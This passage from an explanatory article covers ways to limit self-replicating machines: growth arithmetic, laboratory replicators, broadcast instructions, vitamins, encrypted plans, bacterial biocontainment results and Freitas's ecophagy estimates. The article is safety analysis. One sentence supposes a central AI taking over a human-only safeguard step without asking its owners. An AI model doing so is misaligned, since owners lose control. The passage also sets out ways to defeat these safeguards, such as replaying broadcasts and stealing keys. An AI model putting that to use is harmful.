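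Real machines break down, so it is often more useful to count generations with R, the average number of copies each machine makes. If there are N₀ machines at the start, the next generation has N₀ × R machines, and generation n has N₀ × Rⁿ.

When R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and the number of machines ever made has a limit. If S = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …, then multiplying S by R gives the same sum without its first term, so RS = S − 1 and S = 1 / (1 − R). The total, including the N₀ original machines, is therefore N₀ / (1 − R). For example, 1,000 machines with an R of 0.9 make 900 copies, which make 810, then 729, and so on, and the total approaches 1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000.

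| R | Generation 50, starting from 1,000 machines | Total ever made |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | about 5 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 1.1 | about 117,000 | no limit |

Small changes in R near 1 have large effects. At 0.9, the population has almost disappeared by the fiftieth generation, while at 1.1 that generation is about 117 times as large as the original population. A safety case therefore has to leave a margin for error, because engineers who estimate R at 0.95 but could be wrong by 0.1 can't rule out unlimited growth.

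These figures are averages, and luck matters when there are few machines. Suppose R is 1.1 and the number of copies each machine makes varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution. A line that starts from a single machine then has about an 82% chance of dying out, because the first few machines may all fail before they make a copy. If there are 1,000 machines at the start, some lines will almost certainly survive.

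According to Dercuano's *Self replication changes*, R depends on how long the machines last as well as how quickly they copy themselves. A machine that takes 30 days to make a copy and wears out after 100 days can make three copies. If it wears out after 25 days, it can't finish one, and R is zero. R can also change as the population grows. It might be 3 while parts are plentiful and 0 once they run out, so a high R in a short experiment doesn't mean growth would continue. Both formulas also assume that energy never runs short.

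### What machines have copied so far

According to Freitas and Merkle, robots made of Lego had copied themselves in the laboratory by 2004. The best-known experiment came a year later, when *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) described a robot that Lipson's group had built at Cornell. The robot was a stack of fist-sized plastic cubes, each of which, according to Weiss, contained a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets. Each cube was cut diagonally into two halves that could swivel against each other, so the stack could bend, pick up another cube and put it down elsewhere.

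In the experiment, a stack of four cubes built another stack of four in two and a half minutes, and the unfinished copy helped with its own construction. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* explains that the researchers put the new cubes at "feeding" stations and that the robot drew its power from plates in the floor. The parts were much too complicated by von Neumann's standard, since every cube was already a small robot. The group had shown that a robot could do the assembly without human help. With 100 spare cubes, such robots could make 25 copies before they ran out of cubes.

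*Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005) says that the robots can't replicate unless the experimenters supply more modules. The researchers still concluded that mechanical self-reproduction was possible and not unique to biology, which is fair if "self-reproduction" includes copying in a prepared setting.

RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath, took the opposite approach to the Cornell robot, which assembled parts it couldn't make. A RepRap is a 3D printer that makes many of its own plastic parts but can't assemble them, which puts it in the same category as the blacksmith's tools. The first model could print roughly half of its parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People bought the motors, electronics and metal rods and put the printer together by hand. In May 2008, the team finished assembling the first copy, and within minutes it had printed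 a part for a third printer. Hobbyists then built many more generations. RepRap spread much further than any of the laboratory replicators because people wanted 3D printers and were willing to do the rest of the work.

In 2021, Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and their colleagues reported in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* that xenobots, small clumps of living frog cells, could make copies of themselves. The researchers placed xenobots of about 3,000 cells each in a dish with loose frog stem cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. Piles that were large enough grew into new xenobots, which could swim and make piles in turn.

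Ball-shaped xenobots produced at most two generations of offspring. The researchers then used a computer to search for a better shape and found a C shape, which collected more cells. With C-shaped parents, the longest line reached four generations and ended when the offspring were too small to make large enough piles. The xenobots needed no electricity because the cells contained their own food. But people supplied the cells, and each one already had a complete set of DNA and all the machinery of life, so the xenobots did not have to make the parts they collected.

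Amira Abdel-Rahman and her colleagues at MIT presented a system in 2022 that was closer to a controlled swarm. Its inchworm-like robots carry small magnetic blocks and attach them to a larger structure or to another robot. Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* explains that a computer program calculates how many robots a job needs, then assigns each robot to work on the structure, build a copy of itself or build a bigger robot. Lipson told the magazine that runaway replication wouldn't be an issue because people have to make the blocks in advance. Neil Gershenfeld, whose laboratory developed the system, said at the time that a fully autonomous version was still years away.

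The program works out when an exponentially growing group of robots should stop copying itself and start on the job. Suppose a robot can either make one copy of itself or place ten blocks in a day, and the job needs 320 blocks. One robot working alone would need 32 days. If the robots spend the first three days copying themselves, there will be eight of them, and they can place the blocks in four more days, for a total of seven. After four days of copying, 16 robots would need two more days, for a total of six. After five days, 32 robots would need one more day, which also makes six, but they would use twice as many robot parts as the 16.

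Lipson, now at Columbia University, also co-wrote *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder and colleagues, 2025). Its robots are made of Truss Links, bar-shaped modules that lengthen and shorten and connect by magnets at their ends. Separate links crawled together into flat shapes, which then folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular sides. One tetrahedron added another link and used it like a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill. The researchers call this "metabolism" because a robot can grow or repair itself by absorbing modules from its surroundings or from other robots. The researchers make each module in advance, complete with motors, battery and electronics. When one robot takes modules from another, the total amount of machinery doesn't increase.

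| System | What people supplied | Generations of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell cubes, 2005 | Complete motorised cubes at fixed stations, and power through the floor | One in the reported test |
| RepRap, from 2008 | Motors, electronics, metal parts, plastic, electricity and all the assembly | Many, each with human help |
| Xenobots, 2021 | Living frog cells in a dish | Up to four |
| MIT assemblers, 2022 | Finished blocks and a control program | No fully autonomous copying |
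| Columbia's Truss Links, 2025 | Complete motorised links | None; the robots grew and repaired themselves |

None of these systems came close to complete closure. Between 2005 and 2025, the robots became better at rearranging modules, but people still made the modules. The RepRap made parts but needed people to assemble them. A machine that did both would still need a supply of motors and chips, or a way to make them.

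### Robots in robot factories

Robots are more likely to make other robots in large numbers in factories than in laboratories. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry supported a study of unmanned manufacturing between 1973 and 1976. According to Freitas and Merkle, its goals for such a factory explicitly included "self-reproduction". Robots now weld, machine and carry parts in many factories, including some that make robots, but people still do much of the work.

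Running a factory without people has proved difficult even when it makes ordinary goods. A contributor to *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a former employer that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate production. Its robotic cells machined, cleaned and measured parts, and often ran for six hours or more without help. But some needed frequent attention, and the company always needed workers. This is one person's recollection of one company, though it is consistent with what robot makers have announced.

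In February 2025, the robot maker Apptronik and the manufacturer Jabil announced that Jabil would produce Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo, and test it in its own factories. The planned jobs included sorting, inspecting and delivering parts, and Apollos might one day help build other Apollos. The following month, Figure, another humanoid maker, said that its new factory could produce up to 12,000 robots a year and that it intended to use its own robots on the line. These were plans, and a company looking for investors has reason to make them sound imminent. In January 2026, Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company's Optimus humanoids were not yet doing a significant amount of work in its factories.

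Robots that do part of the labour have the same effect as partial closure. If building one robot takes 100 hours and robots do 5 of them, the same number of workers can build about 5% more robots. If robots do 95 hours, the workers can build 20 times as many. Production could grow many times over while still depending on human workers, who could stop it by refusing to work.

The factories also depend on their suppliers. In April 2025, Musk said China's export restrictions on rare-earth magnets, which go into the robots' motors, had affected Optimus production. A factory staffed entirely by robots would have needed the same magnets.

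## Withholding the instructions and parts that copying needs

Designers can deliberately create a dependence like Tesla's on imported magnets by withholding something a machine would need to copy itself. In the strictest version, the machine cannot make anything.

### Robots that build nothing

A skimmer has no tools for making or joining parts, so it couldn't build another even with complete plans and plenty of spare parts. A software fault or an intruder couldn't change that, because someone would have to add the tools.

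Freitas and Merkle recommend this rule for medical devices that work inside the body, and they apply similar reasoning to other products. They think self-replicating systems may be the key to cheap manufacturing, but see no need to let them out of the factory, where they can make products that don't replicate. These products will also be simpler, smaller and more efficient, because they don't carry copying equipment. A self-copying skimmer would need machines for moulding plastic, winding motors and making chips, which would make it too big to fit in a shoebox.

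Drug makers already sell products without the parts needed to copy them. In 1982, Eli Lilly began producing human insulin with engineered bacteria. The bacteria multiply in the factory, and patients inject only the insulin, which can't copy itself.

Machines that copy themselves will eventually outnumber machines from a factory, but this can take longer than one might expect. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 robots a day, while a single rival robot and each of its copies make one copy a day. After ten days there are 10,000 factory robots and 1,024 rivals. The rivals don't take the lead until the 14th day, and by then the factory's owners could have started building a second one. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a blog post about defence against hostile replicators, adds that factory-made machines can start work immediately, while replicators may be unable to work and copy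 themselves at the same time.

### Factories that build factories

A factory could help to build a second one if its owners wanted it. Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that this is enough to make production grow quickly. A factory's fixed, specialised tools can make the parts of another factory when people order them to. Tools that could also move about, find their own materials and copy themselves would be more complicated without making the factory more productive, so manufacturers would have no economic reason to build such dangerous machines.

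*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) had already described such a factory, in which many tiny fabricators together make a product large enough to see. Small parts join into bigger ones in stages. If each stage combines eight cubes into one twice as wide, 20 stages turn cubes a thousandth of a millimetre wide into one about a metre wide. Phoenix concluded that the factory should be able to duplicate itself. Since it would already have the tools to do so, people would prevent unwanted copies by withholding the instructions and materials.

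The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, compares a machine removed from such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. The comparison fits a single fabricator well, but it fits the whole factory less well, because someone who stole the factory, its instructions and a supply of materials could make more factories.

### The broadcast architecture

In a broadcast architecture, the central computer keeps the building plan and the builders never have all of it. The computer works out the movements needed and sends instructions for them one at a time, such as "move the arm one step left". Every builder makes the movement, discards the instruction and waits for the next one, until it has finished a product or a copy of itself. Drexler suggested sending the instructions to molecule-sized builders as changes in pressure, which simple mechanical parts can detect.

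Suppose a copy takes a million instructions, and the computer stops broadcasting after 600,000. A thousand builders then each have a partly finished copy, and none can continue because none has the other 400,000 instructions. Copying resumes only if someone restarts the broadcast or a builder gets the complete plan in some other way.

The same arrangement makes products easy to change, since the computer only has to send different instructions. Freitas and Merkle add that less abstract instructions should be safer. A builder that follows "one step left" needs no information about what it is building, while one that could follow "build a copy of yourself" would have to contain the plan or be able to work it out.

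Freitas and Merkle compare the builders to ribosomes. A cell's nucleus stores the DNA and sends out instructions as messenger RNA, which up to ten million ribosomes follow to make proteins. If the RNA doesn't arrive, production stops. In one experiment, a molecule that blocked one type of messenger RNA cut production of the corresponding protein by 98%.

The comparison works only inside the cell, because a whole cell carries its own instructions and can multiply wherever it finds food. A broadcast system is safer because people can keep the instructions and the builders in separate places.

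Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if its design prevents it from evolving or surviving mutations, and if it doesn't compete with living things for resources. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, uses the term less strictly. He accepts that no technology is absolutely safe, and uses the term for replicators that are safer because they have several layers of built-in controls.

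### Vitamins

Designers can also withhold a "vitamin", meaning a part or material that the machine needs but can't make or find. Freitas and Merkle designed a molecular builder that makes its products entirely from carbon and hydrogen. To make a copy of itself, it also needs 30 atoms of silicon and 30 of tin for the tips of the new builder's tools. The owners supply these atoms in molecules dissolved in the surrounding liquid. If they leave the molecules out, the builder can go on making products but can't make another builder.

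Making one copy takes a million seconds, or about 12 days, and requires only a dozen vitamin molecules. Such small amounts are inexpensive to supply but hard to guard. If each molecule weighed about 500 times as much as a hydrogen atom, one gram would be enough for 10^20 copies, so a single stolen test tube could remove this barrier to copying. Chips that weigh a gram each would be much easier to count than these molecules.

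Vitamins can also limit where a replicator lives. Freitas and Merkle describe a therapeutic gut bacterium that needs thymidine to survive but lacks the gene for making it. The bacterium gets thymidine from the gut and dies within 72 hours in places without it. But thymidine occurs naturally, so this safeguard would fail anywhere else that had enough of it, a problem that a synthetic vitamin avoids.

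### Other barriers to copying

| Safeguard | What it withholds | What would restore copying |
|---|---|---|
| A required human step | Work that only people do | Someone automates the step |
| Two types of machine that build only each other | The plans or materials for one type | Both types get plans and materials at the same time |
| Large minimum size | Most of the chances for an error to start runaway copying | A small part of the machine proves able to copy itself |
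| An expiry date | The time to make more copies | A fault or an intruder resets the clock |
| Encryption or a checksum | A usable plan after a copying error | Someone with the key writes a new plan |

Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, suggests several steps that could be left to a person, such as shoveling in raw material, carrying buckets of parts between machines, or fitting a fuse in each finished robot. If one worker can fit 500 fuses a day, output can't exceed 500 robots a day, however many robots do the rest of the work. But the owners would save money by giving the job to a machine, and a central AI that controlled robots with hands might be able to take over the job without asking the owners.

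RepRap printers need human work and "vitamins", the parts they can't print, to copy themselves. According to Foresight Institute's *Feynman's path to nanotech part 3*, a RepRap is about a quarter of a self-replicating machine, because it does about half of the part-making and none of the assembly.

Sitaker also describes a scheme with two types of machine, A and B, each of which can build only the other. If ten A machines each build one B a day and the Bs have no plans, there are 300 Bs after 30 days. If both types have plans and materials, and every machine builds one of the other type each day, the total doubles daily and passes 10 billion by the 30th day. The owners can still make as many of either type as they need, as long as they never supply both types at once.

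His argument for large machines starts from cancer. A human body consists of trillions of cells, most of which can divide, so uncontrolled growth can begin in trillions of places. A robot a metre wide takes up as much space as a quadrillion cells that are each a hundredth of a millimetre wide. If only the complete robot can copy itself, uncontrolled copying can begin in one place in that space instead of a quadrillion.

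An expiry date works only if copies inherit the original machine's date. If each copy starts with a full lifetime, the population can continue after the first machines have expired.

A machine or organism can also carry a built-in block on reproduction. Freitas and Merkle describe tobacco plants with one gene that stops seeds from germinating and another that suppresses the first. When the plants pollinate themselves, their seeds grow normally. When they cross with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the seeds can't grow, which keeps the engineered genes from spreading. Other crops with "terminator" genes have had only limited success.

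### Plans that errors destroy

A plan that a machine copies many times will eventually contain an error. Most errors stop the copy from working, but one might disable a safeguard and leave the machine able to reproduce. Designers can reduce this risk by making the meaning of each part of the plan depend on the parts before it.

Suppose a plan consists of the digits 3 1 4 1 5. The machine reads each digit by adding the stored digit to all the earlier stored digits and keeping the last digit of the sum. The stored version is then 3 8 3 7 4. If a copying error changes the 8 to a 9, the machine reads 3 2 5 2 6, so every digit from the error onward is wrong. Proper encryption scrambles the rest of the plan much more thoroughly, and the machine can't build anything from the result.

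A checksum is a number calculated from the whole plan. The machine repeats the calculation and doesn't use the plan if the result differs. With a good 64-bit checksum, a random error has about one chance in 18 billion billion of going unnoticed. Error-correcting codes can also repair small errors. According to a comment on the forum post *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check*, computer memory with such codes already has an error rate a billion times lower than that of human DNA.

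The post itself proposed a more complicated solution, in which robots never copy their own plans. Each robot gets its plan from a supervisor robot, which gets its master copy from a higher supervisor. The master copies are in a different format, so a robot with a damaged plan can't pass it on to others at its own level. If each supervisor served 1,000 robots, a billion robots would need a million supervisors, which would need 1,000 higher supervisors and one top supervisor.

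One reader objected that this only moves the problem up a level, because the supervisors could also mutate or multiply. The post's author replied that the top machines would be few and large, so people could control or destroy them more easily, but conceded that checksums and error correction would probably be enough. A broadcast architecture has a similar weakness. The central controller keeps the plan, so withholding it from the builders gives no protection if the controller itself goes wrong.

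### The Foresight Guidelines

In February 1999, the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, to write safety rules for nanotechnology. Drexler and Merkle took part. The organisers were still debating whether to publish the rules widely when the computer scientist Bill Joy warned about self-replicating technologies in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. They invited him to discuss the draft, and he suggested requiring developers to have insurance.

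Under the early guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The recommended safeguards include making replicators depend on synthetic vitamins and broadcast instructions, giving them expiry dates, and encrypting their plans so that any copying error would ruin them. Designers should run the control signals through the whole machine, so that a piece that breaks off can't work by itself. Replicating systems should keep records of what they make so that people can trace it.

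Version 4, from 2004, is stricter about manufacturing. Following Phoenix and Drexler, it recommends factories that use no self-replicating machines. It also turns the guidelines into scorecards, on which developers, companies and governments rate themselves from 0 to 5 on each rule. The scorecard for developers has eight rules, so the maximum score is 40. A group that scored 0 on avoiding self-replicating machines in its designs could still get 35, so the total is a poor measure of safety.

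By version 6, from 2006, the main concern had become the "autonomous replicator", a machine that contains both the equipment and the instructions for copying itself. A builder in a broadcast system is not an autonomous replicator by this definition, even if it makes thousands of copies when instructed to. Jacobstein, who wrote this version, acknowledges that a skilled and determined adversary could get around most such controls.

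The guidelines were voluntary. Their supporters pointed to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rules on genetic engineering, which many privately funded researchers had followed without being required to. Zyvex, the nanotechnology company where Freitas and Merkle worked, became the guidelines' first corporate supporter in June 2000. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought they might be "a bit too cautious". Jacobstein reports that the open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation made the guidelines harder to accept.

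They briefly had some influence on legislation. In 2003, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a study of safety standards for technologies including self-replicating machines. The final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing.

### Getting round the safeguards

The broadcast architecture dates from a time when memory was expensive. Sitaker points out that the Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, now has a gigabyte of memory. A plan with a million 10-bit instructions takes up 1.25 megabytes, so a gigabyte can hold 800 such plans. A builder with that much memory and a faulty or altered program could record the broadcast and replay it after people switched off the transmitter.

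Sitaker replies that the smallest robots may still have too little memory to store a plan. The paramecium-sized robot from Pennsylvania and Michigan has 512 bits of memory, enough for only 51 of these instructions. Designers of larger robots would have to choose chips with very little memory, even though ordinary chips might be cheaper.

Encrypting the broadcast instructions makes a recording of them harder to use. But the builders need a key to read the instructions, and someone who captured a builder might find it. The owners could limit the damage by changing the key often. They could also make copying require a vitamin, a part the robots cannot make themselves, which a robot with stolen instructions would still lack.

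Checksums and encrypted plans protect against accidents but not against a designer who wants a dangerous machine. Someone with the key can change the plan and calculate a new checksum, and someone starting from scratch can leave the safeguards out. Jacobstein thinks terrorists could build a replicator able to spread in nature, although with considerable difficulty. He also warns that even a 99.99% effective ban could leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it.

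His answer is to monitor for dangerous replicators and build defensive machines that would act like an immune system. He admits that an attacker might turn such a system against the people it protects. Freitas and Merkle would prohibit unsafe replicators by law, and expect defences like those against harmful organisms to work at least as well against machines. These replies may be right, but they rely on enforcement and defence, because an inherently safe design can't stop other people from building an unsafe one.

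### Tests with engineered bacteria

No one has built a free-living machine that could test these safeguards, but biologists have tested similar ones on bacteria. In 1977, Roy Curtiss and his colleagues developed a strain of *E. coli* that needed two nutrients supplied by researchers, according to *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA*, a review of such methods. Researchers measure how well a safeguard works by its escape frequency, the share of cells that grow without the substance they are supposed to need. The NIH recommends a maximum of 10^−8, or one cell in 100 million.

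Withholding a natural nutrient can fail as a safeguard because the environment may supply it. Gallagher, Patel and colleagues (2015) removed genes that *E. coli* needs to make biotin, a vitamin, in *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments*. The bacteria then needed added biotin to grow in a standard laboratory medium, but not in media containing soil or blood.

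Two other studies from 2015 used synthetic amino acids instead. Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, redesigned essential proteins to fold properly only if they contained one of these amino acids. When the researchers also made the bacteria dependent on one of the nutrients from the 1977 strain, the escape frequency was below 6.4 × 10^−11.

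In *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids*, Rovner, Haimovich and colleagues (2015) started with *E. coli* that no longer used one of the genetic code's stop signals. They reassigned that signal to mean "add the synthetic amino acid here" and inserted it into essential genes. Without the amino acid, the cell stops making those proteins partway through. With one altered gene, fewer than about one cell in a million escaped this dependence and grew without the amino acid, according to the review *Recent advances in synthetic biosafety*. With three, the researchers detected no escapes in a week on solid medium or 20 days in liquid.

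Gallagher and colleagues also found that adding a safeguard doesn't always help. They made *E. coli* dependent on synthetic chemicals that switch on an essential gene, but about one cell in a million survived without them. Controlling a second essential gene in the same way didn't lower that rate. Both genes relied on the same repressor, a protein that keeps them switched off, so a single mutation in the repressor's gene disabled both safeguards.

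Separate repressors and backup copies lowered the escape frequency to below 5 × 10^−10. But when the researchers put about a billion of these cells into a litre of liquid without the chemicals, an escaped population appeared after 72 hours. Some cells had survived without multiplying, which probably gave them time to overcome the safeguards one after another.

The team therefore added a kill switch. The cells constantly made an enzyme that can cut their DNA at 645 places, and survived only because a second enzyme, which they needed a synthetic chemical to make, protected those places. In the largest test, the researchers put 790 billion cells with four layers of safeguards into a litre of liquid without the chemicals, and found no living cells after 14 days. They gave the escape frequency as less than 1.3 × 10^−12, which is one divided by the number of cells. This is slightly optimistic,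 because if each cell independently had exactly that chance of escaping, the test would still show no escapes 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below about 3.8 × 10^−12.

Later results vary widely. *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis* reports that fewer than 3.67 in 10 billion cells of another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, escaped their dependence on a synthetic amino acid over 15 days. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* describes 18 strains of *E. coli* that need theophylline, a drug related to caffeine. Their measured escape frequencies ranged from 1.8 × 10^−6 to 2.9 × 10^−5, well above the NIH limit. Most of these figures were at the test's detection limit, so the true rates may be lower.

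The expected number of escapes is the escape frequency multiplied by the number of cells:

| Escape frequency | 10 million cells | 1 billion cells | 1 trillion cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 10^−8 (the NIH limit) | 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1.3 × 10^−12 | 0.000013 | 0.0013 | 1.3 |

A large dose of a live bacterial vaccine contains about ten million cells. At the NIH limit, one such dose in ten would be expected to contain an escaped cell, while a billion cells would contain about ten. Even one escaped cell can matter, because with a doubling time of 56 minutes and enough food, it could have 55 million descendants after a day. But wild bacteria might outcompete it. When Gallagher and colleagues grew escaped cells alongside ordinary ones, the escaped cells' share of the population fell 100-fold in 60 hours.

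### What applies to machines

These escape frequencies don't apply to skimmers. Bacteria escape through random mutations that their descendants inherit, and skimmers have no descendants. Even a factory machine that copied itself would probably make far fewer copies than a flask of bacteria does, and checksums could catch nearly all its copying errors.

Mandell and colleagues say an engineered organism can get around its safeguards by mutating, finding a substitute for the missing nutrient, or acquiring genes from another organism. The last two have close equivalents in machines. A robot that needs a certain chip might find one in a discarded phone, as the biotin-dependent bacteria found biotin in soil. It might also receive a program from another robot, as in the attack that Makris and Finisterre described.

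As the failure of the shared repressor suggests, a robot that needs both a coded broadcast and a coded vitamin has only one effective safeguard if the same stolen key unlocks both. The cells that survived without multiplying are also a warning that a robot that has stopped may still work if it gets its missing part years later.

Layered safeguards work best against random failures. If two independent safeguards each fail in one cell in a million, both fail in only one cell in a trillion. That calculation doesn't apply to a person or an AI deliberately trying to defeat them. A thief who finds the broadcast key and the door code for the vitamin store in the same office has defeated both safeguards at once.

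## Limiting the energy supply

A robot with stolen instructions and parts still can't do anything without energy. Designers can limit how much energy a robot stores, how fast it uses that energy, or where it can get more.

### Storage, power and access

Suppose each skimmer has a 50-watt-hour battery and uses 10 watts, whether it is dragging a full tray at 0.3 metres a second or an empty one at 1 metre a second. A full charge lasts five hours, so a skimmer that left its work with an empty tray could travel 18 kilometres in a straight line, far beyond the edge of a reservoir one kilometre across.

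The battery limits what a skimmer can do on one charge, but if the skimmer could recharge whenever it ran low, the battery wouldn't limit what it did in a year. A limit on power has the same weakness. If the motor circuit can't draw more than 10 watts, the skimmer can use up to 88 kilowatt-hours in a year, or about 1,750 full charges, and twice that in two years.

Let E₀ be the energy in the battery when people cut off the supply, P the most power the robot can draw, and H(t) the energy it has taken in by time t after the cut. The energy it has used by then can't exceed either of these amounts:

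E₀ + H(t) and P × t

The second amount keeps growing for as long as the robot lasts. The first never exceeds E₀ if the robot can't get new energy, because H(t) then stays at zero. Total activity therefore has a limit only if people control the robot's access to new energy. The size of the battery sets that limit, and the power determines how soon the robot can reach it.

This limits how much energy a robot has, but sets no fixed limit on how long it can last. A skimmer that switched off everything except a timer using 0.01 watts could wait three months and still have more than half its charge, if the battery didn't lose charge on its own. So people who have cut off the supply still have to collect the robots.

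The batteries of all 10,000 skimmers hold 500 kilowatt-hours, or 1.8 gigajoules, when full. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) assumed that self-copying machines would use about 100 megajoules to convert each kilogram of matter into more machines. At that rate, the fleet could convert 18 kilograms on one full charge. If skimmers weighed 3 kilograms each and could somehow build others, the fleet could make six, so R would be 0.0006.

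### Ways to supply power

| Method | A real robot | After people cut the supply | What else could power it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small battery | A Kilobot, which stores about half a watt-hour and runs for 3 to 24 hours | Runs until the battery is empty | A new battery |
| Chargers that people control | Amazon's warehouse robots, which charge at set places | Runs until the battery is empty | Any compatible charger |
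| Beamed light | The microrobot from Pennsylvania and Michigan, which runs on about 100 nanowatts | Stops at once | Other light, possibly sunlight |
| Magnetic field | A magnetic rubber strip 3.7 millimetres long, built at a Max Planck institute in Germany, which can walk, swim and jump | Stops at once | Another strong, moving magnet |
| Fuel that is absent from nature | Octobot, a soft robot from Harvard, which moves for four to eight minutes on a millilitre of hydrogen peroxide solution | Runs until the fuel is gone | Someone else's stock of the fuel |

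Small batteries and controlled chargers work best together. If the reservoir's owners switch off the docks, they may have to wait five hours for the last skimmer to run down. A 10-watt-hour battery would shorten the wait to one hour, but the skimmers would spend much more of their time travelling to and from the docks. If the average dock is 250 metres away, a round trip at 0.3 metres a second takes 28 minutes, which is 9% of a five-hour charge and 46% of a one-hour charge.

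A robot powered by beamed light or a magnetic field stops as soon as the supply is cut, because it stores no energy. A magnetic field also keeps the robot close to its source, since the field of a small coil falls to about an eighth when the distance doubles. Light is harder to control outdoors. The microrobot runs on 100 nanowatts, or about 1.4 watts per square metre of its upper surface, and full sunlight supplies about 1,000 watts per square metre. A robot that needs a lamp in the laboratory might therefore run without one on a sunny windowsill.

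An artificial fuel works like a vitamin, except that the robot needs it to move as well as to copy itself. Its weakness is that a fuel absent from nature can still be common wherever people live. Hydrogen peroxide, for example, is widely sold as a bleach and disinfectant. Freitas thought the greatest near-term danger from self-copying machines might come from simple ones that consumed a single uniform, energy-rich material. His main example was tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt. By his estimate, the world's roads contain about 30 billion tonnes of asphalt, and cars would spread the machines.

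### Machines that consume living matter

Freitas's paper is about "ecophagy", popularly called "gray goo", in which tiny self-copying robots turn living matter into more robots. No such robots exist, and Freitas thought they would be difficult to build and very unlikely to arise by accident. He wanted to know how fast they could spread if someone built them.

He first compared the available sources of energy. An average square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter, and each kilogram contains about 10 megajoules of usable energy, for a total of 100 megajoules. Sunlight provides at most about 10 megajoules per square metre in an eight-hour day. The natural radioactivity of rock releases less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the nanorobot designs of the time needed at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of robot. Living matter is also about 23% carbon, the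 main ingredient in many of those designs, compared with 0.03% for the Earth's crust. The robots would therefore use plants and animals for both energy and raw material.

If heat were no obstacle, the robots could spread extremely fast. Freitas estimated that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. One replicator and its copies could consume all life on Earth in a little over two hours if they were always in contact with fresh material. Wind would need about a month to spread the robots around the world from one place, but an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced places could cut this to 40 minutes.

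Waste heat slows the process down. The Earth radiates heat into space at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. In Freitas's simplified model, which ignores greenhouse gases, the Earth is at 8°C when it radiates as much as it receives from the sun. At 12°C, it radiates about 10^16 watts more, which is about 800 times humanity's total energy use in 1998, as estimated in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999). If the robots are to warm the Earth by no more than 4°C, they can't give off more than about 10^16 watts of heat.

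At 100 megajoules per kilogram, converting all 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter would release 5 × 10^23 joules. Dividing this by 10^16 watts gives 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20.

This estimate is rough in two ways that cancel out. In his table, it is the time for the last doubling of the robot population, when only half of the living matter is left, so the heat should be about half as much. But the heat limit also slows the earlier doublings, and since each takes half as long as the next, together they take about as long as the last.

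The robots could spread faster only by making the Earth hotter, which would make them easier to detect. Freitas chose 4°C because he thought climate monitoring would detect a change of about that size immediately. His table gives the shortest possible time for the last doubling at different temperatures and levels of efficiency:

| Average temperature of the Earth | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
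|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 47°C | 7 weeks | 5 days | 1 hour |
| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

At 27°C and 100 megajoules per kilogram, the heat limit would begin to slow the robots when they had converted only 0.001% of living matter. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months. Robots could also stay hidden by spreading very slowly, but plants would grow back in the meantime. Freitas estimated that the robots would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year to outpace the regrowth.

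The figures for sunlight, living matter and radiated heat come from measurements and basic physics. The 70 million atoms, the 100-second copying time and the 100 megajoules per kilogram all describe hypothetical machines. Freitas took the 100-megajoule figure from Drexler, who estimated it for designs not specially meant to save energy. Freitas and Merkle later calculated a theoretical minimum for their own proposed builder, which works out at about 56 megajoules per kilogram of pure carbon. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory. At that efficiency, the skimmers' batteries could convert 18 tonnes instead of 18 kilograms.

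### Replicators that run on sunlight

Freitas also considered "gray dust", a kind of replicator that would float in the air, taking carbon from carbon dioxide and energy from sunlight instead of consuming living matter. A robot about half a micrometre wide could copy itself in roughly 46 minutes. Starting from one robot, the population would block 1% of the world's sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two days.

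If people noticed the dust only when it had dimmed the sun by 1%, they would have about three and a half hours to respond. Freitas suggested that sensitive dust monitors could detect it much earlier. Growth would stop being exponential once the robots shaded one another, because they would be sharing a fixed amount of sunlight.

Another kind, "gray lichens", would live on bare rock and build themselves from silicon, aluminium and other common elements. If they covered all the land on Earth and used 30% of the strongest visible sunlight for eight hours a day, they would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things. Sunlight would limit their power but would not run out, so they would keep growing until they ran out of rock or room.

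### Criticism of the 20 months

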